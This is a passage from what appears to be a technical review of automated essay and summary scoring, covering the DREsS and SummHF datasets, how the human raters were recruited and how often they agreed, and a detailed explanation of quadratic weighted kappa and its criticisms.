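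Shuffling a good essay doesn't reproduce the way weak students write. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) contrasts these rule-based corruptions with a generator trained on the errors that learners make at different levels of proficiency. The corruptions still worked better than asking gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, to write learners' essays at specified score levels. When Yoo and colleagues tried this, gpt-4o wrote mostly good essays. A scoring model trained only on the classroom essays gave them averages above 4 on every trait, although the intended scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5.

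In the same check, CASE's intended and predicted scores had an average QWK of 0.66. This suggests that more damage lowers an essay's apparent quality, but crude damage is easy to detect. On real students' essays, models trained on the same data reached at most 0.49 on any trait.

### The baseline results

Yoo and colleagues tested gpt-4o in May and June 2024 with four prompts. They also trained several models on the human scores, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. All the test essays came from DREsS_New. The figures are QWKs.

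| Grader | Content | Organisation | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, trait names and scale only | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.231 | 0.304 |
| gpt-4o, with trait descriptions | 0.285 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.259 |
| gpt-4o, also asked for feedback | 0.313 | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.290 |
| gpt-4o, with five example essays | 0.361 | 0.475 | 0.367 | 0.428 |
| Llama, trained on DREsS_New | 0.413 | 0.375 | 0.426 | 0.466 |
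| Llama, with DREsS_Std added | 0.581 | 0.608 | 0.574 | 0.563 |
| Llama, with DREsS_CASE added as well | 0.631 | 0.771 | 0.589 | 0.691 |

The trait descriptions made gpt-4o worse at grading. Kucia and colleagues found the same with five other models, which also all graded DREsS essays more harshly when the prompt included the descriptions. They suspect that long instructions interfere with one another. A simpler explanation is that the descriptions cover only essays that earn top marks, so the model compares every essay with an excellent one.

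Giving gpt-4o five examples, one from each of five score bands, raised its total QWK from 0.304 to 0.428. That is nearly as good as Llama after training on about 1,370 classroom essays. Using a bigger model didn't help much. The five models that Yoo and colleagues trained on DREsS_New alone all had total QWKs between 0.463 and 0.475, and the largest had 20 billion parameters. gpt-4o is an old model, so its figures are a baseline for this dataset but weak evidence about current graders.

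Older scoring systems also did poorly on DREsS. NPCR has a published QWK of 0.817 on ASAP but reached 0.507 after training on DREsS. The smaller number of real essays in DREsS and the single rating for each seem more likely causes than the larger number of possible scores, which Han and colleagues suggest. They say the DREsS total has 25 possible values while ASAP has four to six, but three of the eight ASAP prompts have more than six.

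The increase to 0.691 would mean little if the training data had included damaged copies of the test essays. Yoo and colleagues say that, to prevent this, they separated the training, validation and test essays before applying CASE. Anyone who trains on the released synthetic essays and draws a new test set from DREsS_New would have to check for such copies again.

With that leak ruled out, the result is good evidence that the instructors' scores follow patterns that gpt-4o missed, because a model can't predict random noise in the scores of essays it has never seen. Inconsistent scoring by the instructors therefore can't explain all of the low agreement from prompting.

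Those patterns may not all concern writing quality. Yoo and colleagues split the essays at random, so the same prompts, and very likely the same instructors and students, appear in both the training and test sets. Llama could have learned that essays on one prompt tend to score higher, or learned one instructor's grading habits. A test on essays graded by instructors whose grades were not in the training data would show how much of the gain remains.

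It is also hard to explain why the gain from CASE is so large. In a separate comparison with the amount of training held equal, adding only the CASE essays to DREsS_New raised Llama's total QWK from 0.464 to 0.692, while adding essays written by gpt-4o raised it to just 0.467. For organisation, the CASE essays raised it from 0.375 to 0.780, even though few students write their sentences in random order. This may be partly because CASE supplies equal numbers of essays at every score, so the model stops giving nearly every essay a middling score. Even so, 0.780 is very high agreement with one instructor's opinion of organisation, and another team should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

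## The SummHF summaries and their seven-point ratings

SummHF contains summaries instead of essays. Most are only a sentence or two long, and language models wrote most of them. Freelancers working for OpenAI scored them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how the company collected the data.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes how researchers trained a model to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website. Such models were usually trained to imitate human-written summaries, which the researchers considered a poor stand-in for writing good ones. They instead showed people pairs of summaries, asked which was better and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. They then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. This worked up to a point, but with too much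 of this training the reward model's scores stopped tracking human preferences.

The collection has 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who posted it. Roughly two thirds are about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit because news articles are too easy to summarise by copying their opening sentences, but they also tested their models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

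### Comparisons and ratings

SummHF consists mainly of 64,832 comparisons, in each of which a person chose the better of two summaries of a post. People also rated a smaller set of summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Testing an LLM grader that scores one text at a time requires these ratings.

The documentation for the data, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), lists the comparisons and the ratings in separate folders. The ratings cover summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. A public copy, Baselight's *OpenAI Summarization Corpus*, has 14,897 rated summaries and 178,944 comparisons, nearly three times the published number of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues list labels totalling about 64,700 as training data for their final reward model, so the published number probably leaves out comparisons collected for evaluation.

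### The rubric

The rubric describes three of the seven levels for each trait. The wording below is shortened.

| Trait | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Completely wrong or made up | At least one substantial statement that the post doesn't support or that contradicts it | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
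| Coverage | Nothing relevant to the post | Leaves out at least one important thing a reader needs to understand the situation | Includes everything important |
| Overall | Terrible | Okay, but could be significantly improved | An excellent representation of the post |

A summary that includes anything not in the post, however small, can't score higher than 5 for accuracy.

Suppose a student posts that her flatmate borrowed her bicycle without asking and left it unlocked, and someone stole it. The flatmate has offered to pay half the price, and the student asks whether she should insist on the full price. A model summarises the post as "My flatmate borrowed my new bike and it got stolen. What should I do?"

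The summary is perfectly clear, so it gets a 7 for coherence. It calls the bike "new", which isn't in the post, so accuracy is at most 5, and 5 seems right for such a small error. Coverage is about 4, because the summary leaves out the offer to pay half, which is what the student is asking about. Deleting "new" would raise accuracy to 7 and leave the other two scores unchanged.

The rule also applies to summaries written by people. In OpenAI's sample record, a human-written summary of a football story puts Newcastle United 13th in the table, which the article doesn't mention. The rater questioned this in a note and gave the summary a 5 for accuracy.

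Raters didn't always follow the rule. Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a news story about a 19-month-old girl whom airline staff removed from a plane. One model's summary says the family's son refused to wear a seatbelt, yet it got a 6 for accuracy. An LLM grader that correctly gave it a 5 or less would disagree with the human score.

The raters also had more guidance than most LLM graders get. OpenAI gave them example summaries with scores and explanations, and answers to common questions. A grader that receives only the rubric has no examples showing how a 5 for coverage differs from a 6.

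### How the traits combine into the overall score

The DREsS total is the sum of three trait scores, whereas SummHF raters give the overall score directly. The instructions include no formula and allow the score to reflect the other three traits "as well as others you feel are important". Two raters could therefore both follow the rubric and score the bicycle summary differently, one giving it a 4 overall because the real question is missing and the other a 5 because a reader would still understand roughly what happened.

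Two of the published examples show how much the weighting can vary. Both are human-written summaries rated 4 for accuracy and 7 for coherence. The summary of a Reddit post about dating was rated 7 for coverage and 6 overall, while the summary of the airline story was rated 6 for coverage but only 3 overall.

In most of the examples, though, the overall score is close to the coverage score. Stiennon and colleagues print all four scores for 37 summaries of five texts. The overall and coverage scores are equal for 24 summaries, differ by one point for 12 and differ by three for the airline summary. Coherence scores hardly vary, since 34 of the 37 summaries got a 7. The sample is small, but they also report that coverage correlates strongly with overall quality across models and that every model scored high on coherence.

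A grader could therefore score every trait correctly and still get the overall score wrong. One model summarised a long post about a missed work schedule as "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." The summary got 7 for accuracy, 7 for coherence and 3 for coverage, which average 5.7, but only 2 overall. Across the 37 examples, the trait averages are a mean of 1.5 points higher than the raters' overall scores. Researchers who build an overall score this way would see a large severity bias caused by their own formula.

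### The labelers

OpenAI hired the raters, whom Stiennon and colleagues call labelers, through the freelancing website Upwork and the data-labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino.

New labelers began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some comparisons, they got immediate feedback showing which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept only the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and it later dismissed the weakest. Labelers were paid by the hour, so they had no direct incentive to rush.

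Before comparing two summaries, each labeler wrote down their interpretation of each one without seeing the post. This helped expose ambiguities that someone who had read it would miss. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. They also held office hours and discussed disagreements with labelers on video calls.

OpenAI chose and trained the labelers to share its researchers' idea of a good summary. A grader that matches their scores has therefore matched that idea, which may differ from what Reddit users want from a summary.

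The researchers checked the quality of the ratings with a smaller version of this process. They rated some summaries themselves, wrote the instructions, ran a trial with a few labelers and then brought in more.

### Agreement on comparisons

All of the figures in the table are for comparisons, where guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Who agreed | Agreement | Which comparisons |
|---|---|---|
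| Labelers with researchers | 77% | Pairs written by one small model |
| Researchers with each other | 73% | Pairs written by the same model |
| Labelers with each other | 72% | Training data |
| One labeler with researchers | 72% | Training data judged by several labelers |
| Majority of three labelers with researchers | 77% | The same training data |

In the first two rows, measured agreement is higher between labelers and researchers than among researchers, but the margins of error, 2 points for the first figure and 4 for the second, are too large to establish a real difference. The labeler–researcher figures also leave out cases where either person had no preference, which probably makes agreement look higher.

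Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, where one model had written both summaries, to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest pairs. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed with each other.

The gain from using three labelers suggests that much of the disagreement was random. Suppose every labeler and researcher independently picked the better summary 83% of the time. Two of them would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three labelers would match a researcher 78% of the time, close to the actual 77%. Even so, OpenAI usually collected only one judgement per comparison, to cover more pairs.

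### No published agreement for the ratings

None of these figures can serve as a baseline for a grader that scores from 1 to 7, because two labelers can agree on every pair even if one scores far more harshly than the other.

Stiennon and colleagues publish no agreement statistic for the ratings themselves. The nearest figure is 66.9% agreement between labelers on news summaries. Labelers rated these summaries, so the figure probably measures how often two labelers' ratings put a pair of summaries in the same order. If so, it has the same limitation.

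*An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much such ratings vary. Five people rated each summary on the same four traits. After the researchers removed outliers, the variance of the overall ratings for Reddit summaries was between 0.63 and 1.05, depending on how the summary had been written, which is a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1 point. Those raters weren't OpenAI's, so the result doesn't establish how much the SummHF ratings vary.

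The highest QWK in Hong and colleagues' tests on SummHF was 0.46. Without a figure for agreement between human raters, we cannot tell whether the result is close to that level or far below it.

### The spread of scores and the ceiling

The sources of the rated summaries included small models not trained to summarise, the trained summarisers, people, and programs that copied the title or the first few sentences. The table shows some of the average ratings for summaries of news articles. "6.7B" means a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

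| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model with no training in summarisation | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model trained on human feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| People | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
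| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

An article's first three sentences, copied as a summary, were rated higher than the human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised by this and examined 20 cases where the copied sentences scored at least three points higher. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. They suspect that the news sites wrote these summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.

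Longer summaries also tended to score higher. Across all ten sources that Stiennon and colleagues list, average length and average score have a correlation of 0.92, so a grader that only counted characters would put the sources in nearly the same order as the human ratings.

On Reddit posts, 45% of the summaries from the 6.7B model trained on human feedback received the top overall rating of 7, compared with 20% from the equivalent model trained by imitation and 23% of those by the people who wrote the posts. Two summaries rated 7 may differ in quality, but the ratings don't distinguish them, so they are a weak test of whether a grader can rank good summaries.

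The mix of sources determines how many scores reach this ceiling, so test results on SummHF depend on which summaries the researchers chose. Hong and colleagues tested on 1,038 summaries and calibrated on another 200, together about 8% of the ratings. The test scores have a mean of 4.69 and a standard deviation of 1.74, which is 29% of the score range, compared with about 20% in ASAP 2.0 and DREsS.

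### Reddit posts or news articles

Hong and colleagues don't say whether their 1,038 summaries are of Reddit posts, news articles or both. OpenAI asked labelers to give less weight for news than for Reddit posts to how smoothly the sentences read and to whether the summary matched the purpose of the original. A grader that used the Reddit rubric on news summaries would therefore apply a slightly different standard than the labelers did.

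Token counts suggest that Hong and colleagues graded summaries of Reddit posts rather than full-length news articles. Four of their five grading methods used slightly fewer tokens per summary in SummHF than per essay in DREsS, where classroom essays average 313 words, or roughly 400 tokens. Reddit posts in SummHF have at most 512 tokens, while Stiennon and colleagues allowed up to 1,999 for their models trained on news. Full-length articles would probably have made the totals much higher than those for DREsS. The fifth method used more tokens on SummHF, but its prompt included the full rubric, which is long for SummHF.

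The set is therefore probably mostly Reddit posts. However, OpenAI's sample record of a rated news summary is marked "test", so a researcher who chose the test portion could have ended up with news. Hong and colleagues could also have shortened the articles.

### Summaries from the models of 2020

The models that produced these summaries are now very old, and many of their mistakes are basic, such as changing a daughter into a son. In one summary, an employee was scheduled for the wrong week, when in fact she hadn't been scheduled at all. Several summaries just repeat the title of the post.

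Current models make such mistakes far less often in short summaries, and most of their summaries would probably get a 6 or 7 on this rubric. A grader that agrees well with the SummHF ratings may be good at separating a useless summary from a decent one, which is much easier than finding one subtle error in an otherwise excellent summary.

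## How agreement is measured, and how the spread of scores changes it

Suppose a teacher and an LLM grader each score the same twelve essays from 1 to 6.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The grader matches the teacher on six essays and differs by one point on four and by two points on G and J. Studies of LLM graders summarise results like these with five common statistics.

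| Statistic | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of essays with identical scores | 50% |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the miss in points, ignoring its direction | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line | 0.74 |
| Spearman correlation | The same, after replacing each score with its rank | 0.70 |
| QWK | Agreement beyond chance, with each miss squared | 0.71 |

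The two correlations don't measure severity. If the grader took another point off every essay (with the scale extended down to 0), both correlations would stay the same, but exact agreement would fall to 17% and QWK to 0.48. For this reason, Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) argue in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* that correlation should not be the main measure for a grader whose job is to assign the right score.

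### How QWK works

QWK compares the grader's actual errors with the errors it would make if someone shuffled its scores among the essays. The actual squared errors average 1.0. To get the shuffled figure, pair each of the teacher's twelve scores with each of the grader's twelve scores. The squared gaps in those 144 pairs average 3.5, so

QWK = 1 − 1.0 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71

Other versions of kappa make the same comparison but penalize misses differently. Linear kappa penalizes a miss in proportion to its size, without squaring it, and is 0.55 for this grader. Cohen's original kappa penalizes every miss equally and is 0.37. A "kappa" figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the weights. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which quadratic weights gave a higher value than linear weights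 in 19. It also warns that researchers could choose lenient weights to make agreement look better.

QWK has a second form that makes its behaviour much easier to understand. It needs three quantities:

- The *mean* of each set of scores.
- The *variance* of each set, which is the average squared distance from its mean, or the standard deviation squared.
- The *covariance* of the two sets, which is positive when essays that score above average with the teacher also tend to score above average with the grader.

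Call the teacher's scores x and the grader's scores y. The average squared gap between the two scores for the same essay is

var x + var y + (mean x − mean y)² − 2 × cov(x, y)

Shuffling removes any connection between the two sets, so the covariance term disappears and the average squared gap becomes

var x + var y + (mean x − mean y)²

QWK is 1 minus the first quantity divided by the second. Everything but the covariance cancels on top, which leaves

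**QWK = 2 × cov(x, y) ÷ [var x + var y + (mean x − mean y)²]**

For the twelve essays, the covariance is 1.25, the variances are 1.92 and 1.47, and the means differ by a third of a point. The formula gives 2.5 ÷ 3.5, which is again 0.71.

Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derive an equivalent form from the usual definition. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give the same formula but multiply the squared difference in means by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of texts, because they calculate variances by dividing by n − 1 instead of n.

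### What the formula implies

The usual definition of QWK divides every squared gap by the square of the scale's width. It does so in both averages, so the width cancels and can be left out of the formula. Doubling all 24 scores above would put them on a scale from 2 to 12 and leave QWK at 0.71.

When the correlation is positive, QWK cannot be higher than the correlation. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. QWK is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference in means, and this sum is never smaller than twice the product of the standard deviations. The two statistics are equal only when the means and standard deviations match, so any severity bias or difference in spread lowers QWK below the correlation.

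Medical researchers often compare two instruments with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is almost the same statistic as QWK. Lin introduced it in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) to measure how closely pairs of readings fall on the line where both are equal. The documentation for Genstat, a statistics program from VSNi, gives it as the Pearson correlation multiplied by a correction for differences in mean and spread. Multiplying that out produces the QWK formula. For the twelve essays, the correlation is 0.744 and the correction is 0.960, and their product is 0.714. The grader's harshness and narrower spread put QWK only 4% below the correlation, so most of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from putting essays in the wrong order.

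In 1973 Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed that, except in small samples, QWK is also an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. QWK therefore measures how well two sets of scores distinguish between texts, as well as how closely they agree. There are several intraclass correlations, and the one de Raadt and colleagues study ignores differences in mean. It always falls between QWK and the Pearson correlation when the correlation is positive, and for the twelve essays it is 0.738.

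The formula also shows that the grader with the smallest errors can have the lower QWK. Suppose a grader's correlation with the human scores is 0.7 and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Squared error is smallest when the grader's scores are closer to the average than the human scores are, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The grader's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then 0.71 points and its QWK is 0.66. Stretching its scores to a standard deviation of 1 raises the typical error to 0.77 points, but also raises QWK to 0.70. Vaughn and Justice prove that, for linear models, the scores that maximise QWK are the least-squares predictions stretched by a constant. A researcher who fits a grader to the human scale therefore has to choose between reducing error and raising QWK. Haberman (2019), in *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction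 Accuracy*, treats these as separate kinds of measure with different appropriate uses.

### What a wide spread of human scores does

A corpus with widely spread scores can be harder or easier to match, depending on why the human scores vary. The essays may differ in quality, or the raters may be inconsistent.

Suppose a human score is the essay's true quality plus some random rater noise, and the grader's score is the true quality plus some random error of its own. If the noise and the error are unrelated and average zero, the covariance is just the variance in true quality. The formula becomes

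QWK = 2 × true variance ÷ (2 × true variance + rater noise variance + grader error variance)

| | True variance | Rater noise variance | Grader error variance | Variance of human scores | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| More varied essays | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| Noisier raters | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.57 |

In the last two rows, the human scores are equally spread out and the grader is equally accurate, but its QWK is 0.89 in one and 0.57 in the other. Determining which situation a corpus is in requires a second human rating of the same texts, because the spread alone cannot distinguish them.

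The number of score levels mainly affects exact agreement. Suppose the differences between the grader's and the teacher's assessments of essays are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If a difference of less than half a point counts as a match, the two match about 38% of the time. On a scale with half points, the difference must be less than a quarter of a point, so they match about 20% of the time. Exact agreement will therefore be lower on the 25-level DREsS total than on ASAP 2.0, even for equally good graders.

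### The same grader without the extreme essays

Removing the best and worst texts can sharply lower a grader's QWK without changing its errors on the remaining texts, an effect called range restriction. An example is dropping the six essays that the teacher scored 1, 2, 5 or 6 and keeping the six that she scored 3 or 4.

| | All twelve essays | Only those scored 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 50% |
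| Mean absolute error | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Severity bias | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Teacher's standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| Grader's standard deviation | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The grader makes the same mix of errors in both columns, but under the conventional labels that *Beyond Holistic Scores* uses, its agreement is "substantial" on the full set and "poor" on the middle six. These labels are therefore close to useless unless the spread of the scores is also reported.

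Both QWKs are correct. The grader is good at telling a 2 from a 5 but bad at telling a 3 from a 4, so it would be fairly useful for sorting a whole state's essays and nearly useless for ranking a class of similar students. QWK will probably be lower in a single class than in a broad corpus, even if the students write on the same prompts. Adding essays from the top and bottom of the scale will usually raise QWK, even if the grader is unchanged.

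### When most texts get the same score

Exact agreement tends to be highest when human scores vary little, even if the grader can't tell essays apart. Suppose 80 of 100 essays have a human score of 4, ten have a 3 and ten have a 5. A grader that gives every essay a 4 matches the human score on 80 essays. A second grader matches it on eight of the ten 3s and eight of the ten 5s, but wrongly gives a 3 or a 5 to 20 of the essays that humans scored 4. The second grader matches on only 76 essays, although it finds most of the weaker and stronger essays and the first finds none.

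| | Always gives a 4 | Tries to tell the essays apart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 76% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| QWK | 0 | 0.57 |

The first grader does better on exact agreement and average error, even though it gives every essay the same score. Its QWK is 0 because constant scores have no covariance with the human scores. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), a study of scoring essays through their traits, justifies using QWK partly because always choosing the most frequent score can reach 60% accuracy or more.

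### Pooling prompts with different averages

Pooling the original ASAP prompts inflates QWK because their scales differ, but pooling can also inflate it when prompts share a scale. Suppose pupils find one prompt hard and another easy, so human scores average 2.5 on the first and 4.5 on the second, and the grader's averages match. Within each prompt, the human and grader scores each have a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.2, so the grader's QWK is 0.4 on each prompt.

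If each prompt has the same number of essays, pooling them adds 1 to both variances and 1 to the covariance, because each prompt's average is one point from the overall average. QWK is then 2 × 1.2 ÷ (1.5 + 1.5), or 0.8. It has doubled because the grader, like the human raters, gives lower scores on the harder prompt, although it is no better at judging two essays on the same prompt.

Differences between grades or between models can also inflate agreement, as differences between prompts do. ASAP 2.0 mixes grades 6, 8 and 10 in its test set, and SummHF mixes summaries from weak and strong models. If the groups differ in average quality, part of a pooled QWK measures how well the grader tells the groups apart. That ability is useful if the grader will score the same mixture, but it doesn't help a teacher whose pupils are all in one grade and answering the same question.

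### Why figures from two corpora cannot be ranked

A grader could be equally accurate on two corpora and get very different QWKs. Suppose a grader has no severity bias, its scores are as spread out as the human scores, and its typical error is a fifth of the score range. Given the standard deviations in the test sets that Hong and colleagues used, it would get a QWK of 0.51 on ASAP 2.0, 0.54 on the DREsS total and 0.76 on SummHF. The SummHF figure is higher because the ratings are more spread out relative to their scale.

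A QWK of 0.6 on SummHF could thus reflect larger errors than a QWK of 0.5 on ASAP 2.0. Rater noise, the mix of prompts and the number of score levels also differ between the corpora, so adjusting for the spread would not make the figures comparable. Comparing two graders within one corpus is much safer, provided they scored the same texts and the researchers calculated QWK the same way.

### Criticisms of QWK

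Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, make the most detailed case against relying on QWK alone for essay scoring. They trained conventional scoring models on six ASAP prompts and varied how they combined the two human ratings into a reference score. Summing the ratings nearly always gave a higher QWK than averaging them or taking the higher one. On prompt 1, one model's QWK was 0.714 with the average and 0.784 with the sum.

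Summing the two ratings instead of averaging them raised QWK, probably because of rounding. Doewes and colleagues attribute the increase to the sum's wider scale, but the width of the scale cancels out of QWK. The sum is exactly twice the average, so without rounding the two should give identical results. If the researchers rounded the average to a whole point, they discarded every half point, which added error to both the reference scores and the predictions. The unweighted kappas support this explanation. The same model's kappa was 0.525 with the average and 0.347 with the sum, as one would expect if the sum had more score levels to match.

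A testing organisation could still accept or reject a model depending on whether it averaged or summed the same two ratings. On prompt 3, one model reached 0.675 with the average and 0.702 with the sum, and the usual minimum is 0.70.

Doewes and colleagues also give a small example in which scores of 1, 2 and 3, rearranged to create two errors, produce a QWK of 0.50. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 with the same two errors produce nearly 0.79. QWK rises because the third essay is now further from the other two, which increases the spread of the scores, though Doewes and colleagues again attribute the rise to the rating scale.

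In another of their examples, two raters agree 99.8% of the time but have a QWK of 0.488. Both raters give nearly every essay a 9. They disagree about four of the five essays that either scored below 9, so there is very little evidence that they can recognise a weaker essay. QWK seems more informative here, although a researcher would want many more weak essays before drawing any conclusion.

QWK also depends on where the agreements fall on the scale. Doewes and colleagues altered a table of results for ASAP prompt 4, where scores run from 0 to 3, while keeping exact agreement at 66%. Moving most of the agreements to a score of 1 lowered QWK from 0.765 to 0.599. In a related table, moving a large block of agreements from a middle score to the end of the scale raised QWK from 0.599 to 0.855. Both changes follow from the formula, because they altered the spread of the scores and left the errors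 unchanged.

*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012) shows that on a scale with an odd number of levels, if one rater's scores are symmetrical around the middle, QWK doesn't depend on how often both raters choose the middle score. For example, these raters could both give 3 out of 5 to a thousand more essays without changing their QWK. The paper recommends linear weights when reporting a single index. In tests by Doewes and colleagues, linear kappa was also less affected by how they combined the ratings. Linear kappa would still vary with the spread of scores, and it would need a new pass mark because 0.70 was chosen for QWK.

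Some researchers go further and propose replacing kappa altogether. Yannakoudakis and Cummins simulated 5,000 human scores and a grader that got a quarter of them wrong by two points. When they changed the spread of the human scores but kept the average error constant, QWK changed too. They recommend Gwet's AC coefficient with quadratic weights, usually called AC2, which subtracts less for chance when most texts get the same score. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, also favour versions of AC2, after finding that QWK can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, how unevenly its scores are distributed and the score range.

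One of Yannakoudakis and Cummins' own examples shows a drawback of switching from kappa to the AC coefficient. Of 100 essays, 80 deserve to pass. The first grader passes 20 of those 80 and none of the 20 bad essays. The second passes 60 of the good essays and 15 of the bad ones. Kappa is 0.12 for the first grader and 0 for the second. Yannakoudakis and Cummins think the second should score higher because it agrees with the human decisions more often. But it passes 75% of the good essays and 75% of the bad ones, so its decisions contain no information about quality. AC is −0.20 for the first grader and 0.46 for the second. AC is reasonable for estimating how often a grader will match a person on a similar mixture of essays, but it can fail to reveal that a grader has learned only the pass rate.

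Two other complaints apply to more than QWK. The quadratic penalty treats the gap between a 1 and a 2 as equal to the gap between a 4 and a 5, but Vaughn and Justice note that these gaps may not be equal in essay scores. *Beyond Holistic Scores* adds that the penalty may not match the meaning of the rubric. For a student, a one-point error that crosses the pass mark can matter more than a two-point error that doesn't. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) argues that QWK captures only broad agreement and hides what the scores depend on, such as coherence or factual accuracy. Any statistic calculated from the scores alone has this limitation. The paper proposes also testing graders with deliberately altered essays.

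### Why keep it

QWK reflects a grader's ranking, severity and spread in one figure, and all three matter to people who use the grades. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) similarly defends QWK, arguing that in educational assessment the order of the essays and closeness to human judgement matter more than raw numerical error.

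The choice of statistic matters less when the two raters have similar means and spreads. de Raadt and colleagues simulated pairs of raters scoring 200 items on a five-point scale, with 10,000 repetitions for each set of conditions. When the raters' correlation was high and their means differed by half a standard deviation, QWK was within 0.10 of the Pearson correlation in 92% of the repetitions. The choice is therefore less of a concern for trained human raters than for LLM graders, whose mean scores can be much further from the human mean.

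Results are also easier to combine when studies report the same statistic. Li and colleagues could record QWK for only 38 of their 65 studies of LLM essay scoring. They had to use a correlation for another 22, and this mixture of statistics was one reason they could not calculate an average level of agreement. The problem would get worse if each new study used a different statistic.

QWK compares only two sets of scores at a time, so some studies need another statistic. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) had two to five human ratings for each of 631 student responses, so they used Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle any number of raters and missing ratings. They found that replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement among the raters on 91 of 103 criteria.

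### What to report beside it

It makes sense to keep QWK as the main figure, but a study should also report the severity bias, both standard deviations and the correlation. Readers can use these to calculate QWK and see why it is low.

The testing organisation ETS already combines several checks. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three rules in wide use:

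- QWK or the correlation should be at least 0.70, a threshold that corresponds to the automated scores accounting for roughly half the variance in the human scores.
- QWK with a human rater should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The difference in means should be less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The grader of the twelve essays passes the first rule with a QWK of 0.71. It fails the third because its scores are lower than the teacher's, on average, by 0.24 of her standard deviation. The second rule can't be applied without another teacher's scores.

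A *confusion matrix* counts how often each human score went with each grader score, which gives detail that no summary statistic contains. Here is the matrix for the twelve essays.

| Teacher's score | Grader: 1 | Grader: 2 | Grader: 3 | Grader: 4 | Grader: 5 | Grader: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
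| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The grader never gives a 6, and the two scores that are off by two points are both too low. With a pass mark of 4, it would fail two of the six pupils the teacher passed and pass one she failed.

Studies should report these figures separately for each prompt, with the number of texts and a margin of error. In a small sample, a single text can change the result. If the grader had given essay G a 4 instead of a 2, its QWK on the twelve essays would have been 0.80.

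## How closely uncalibrated graders match the human scores

A grader is uncalibrated when researchers take its scores as they stand, without first fitting them to human scores.

### A synthesis of 65 studies

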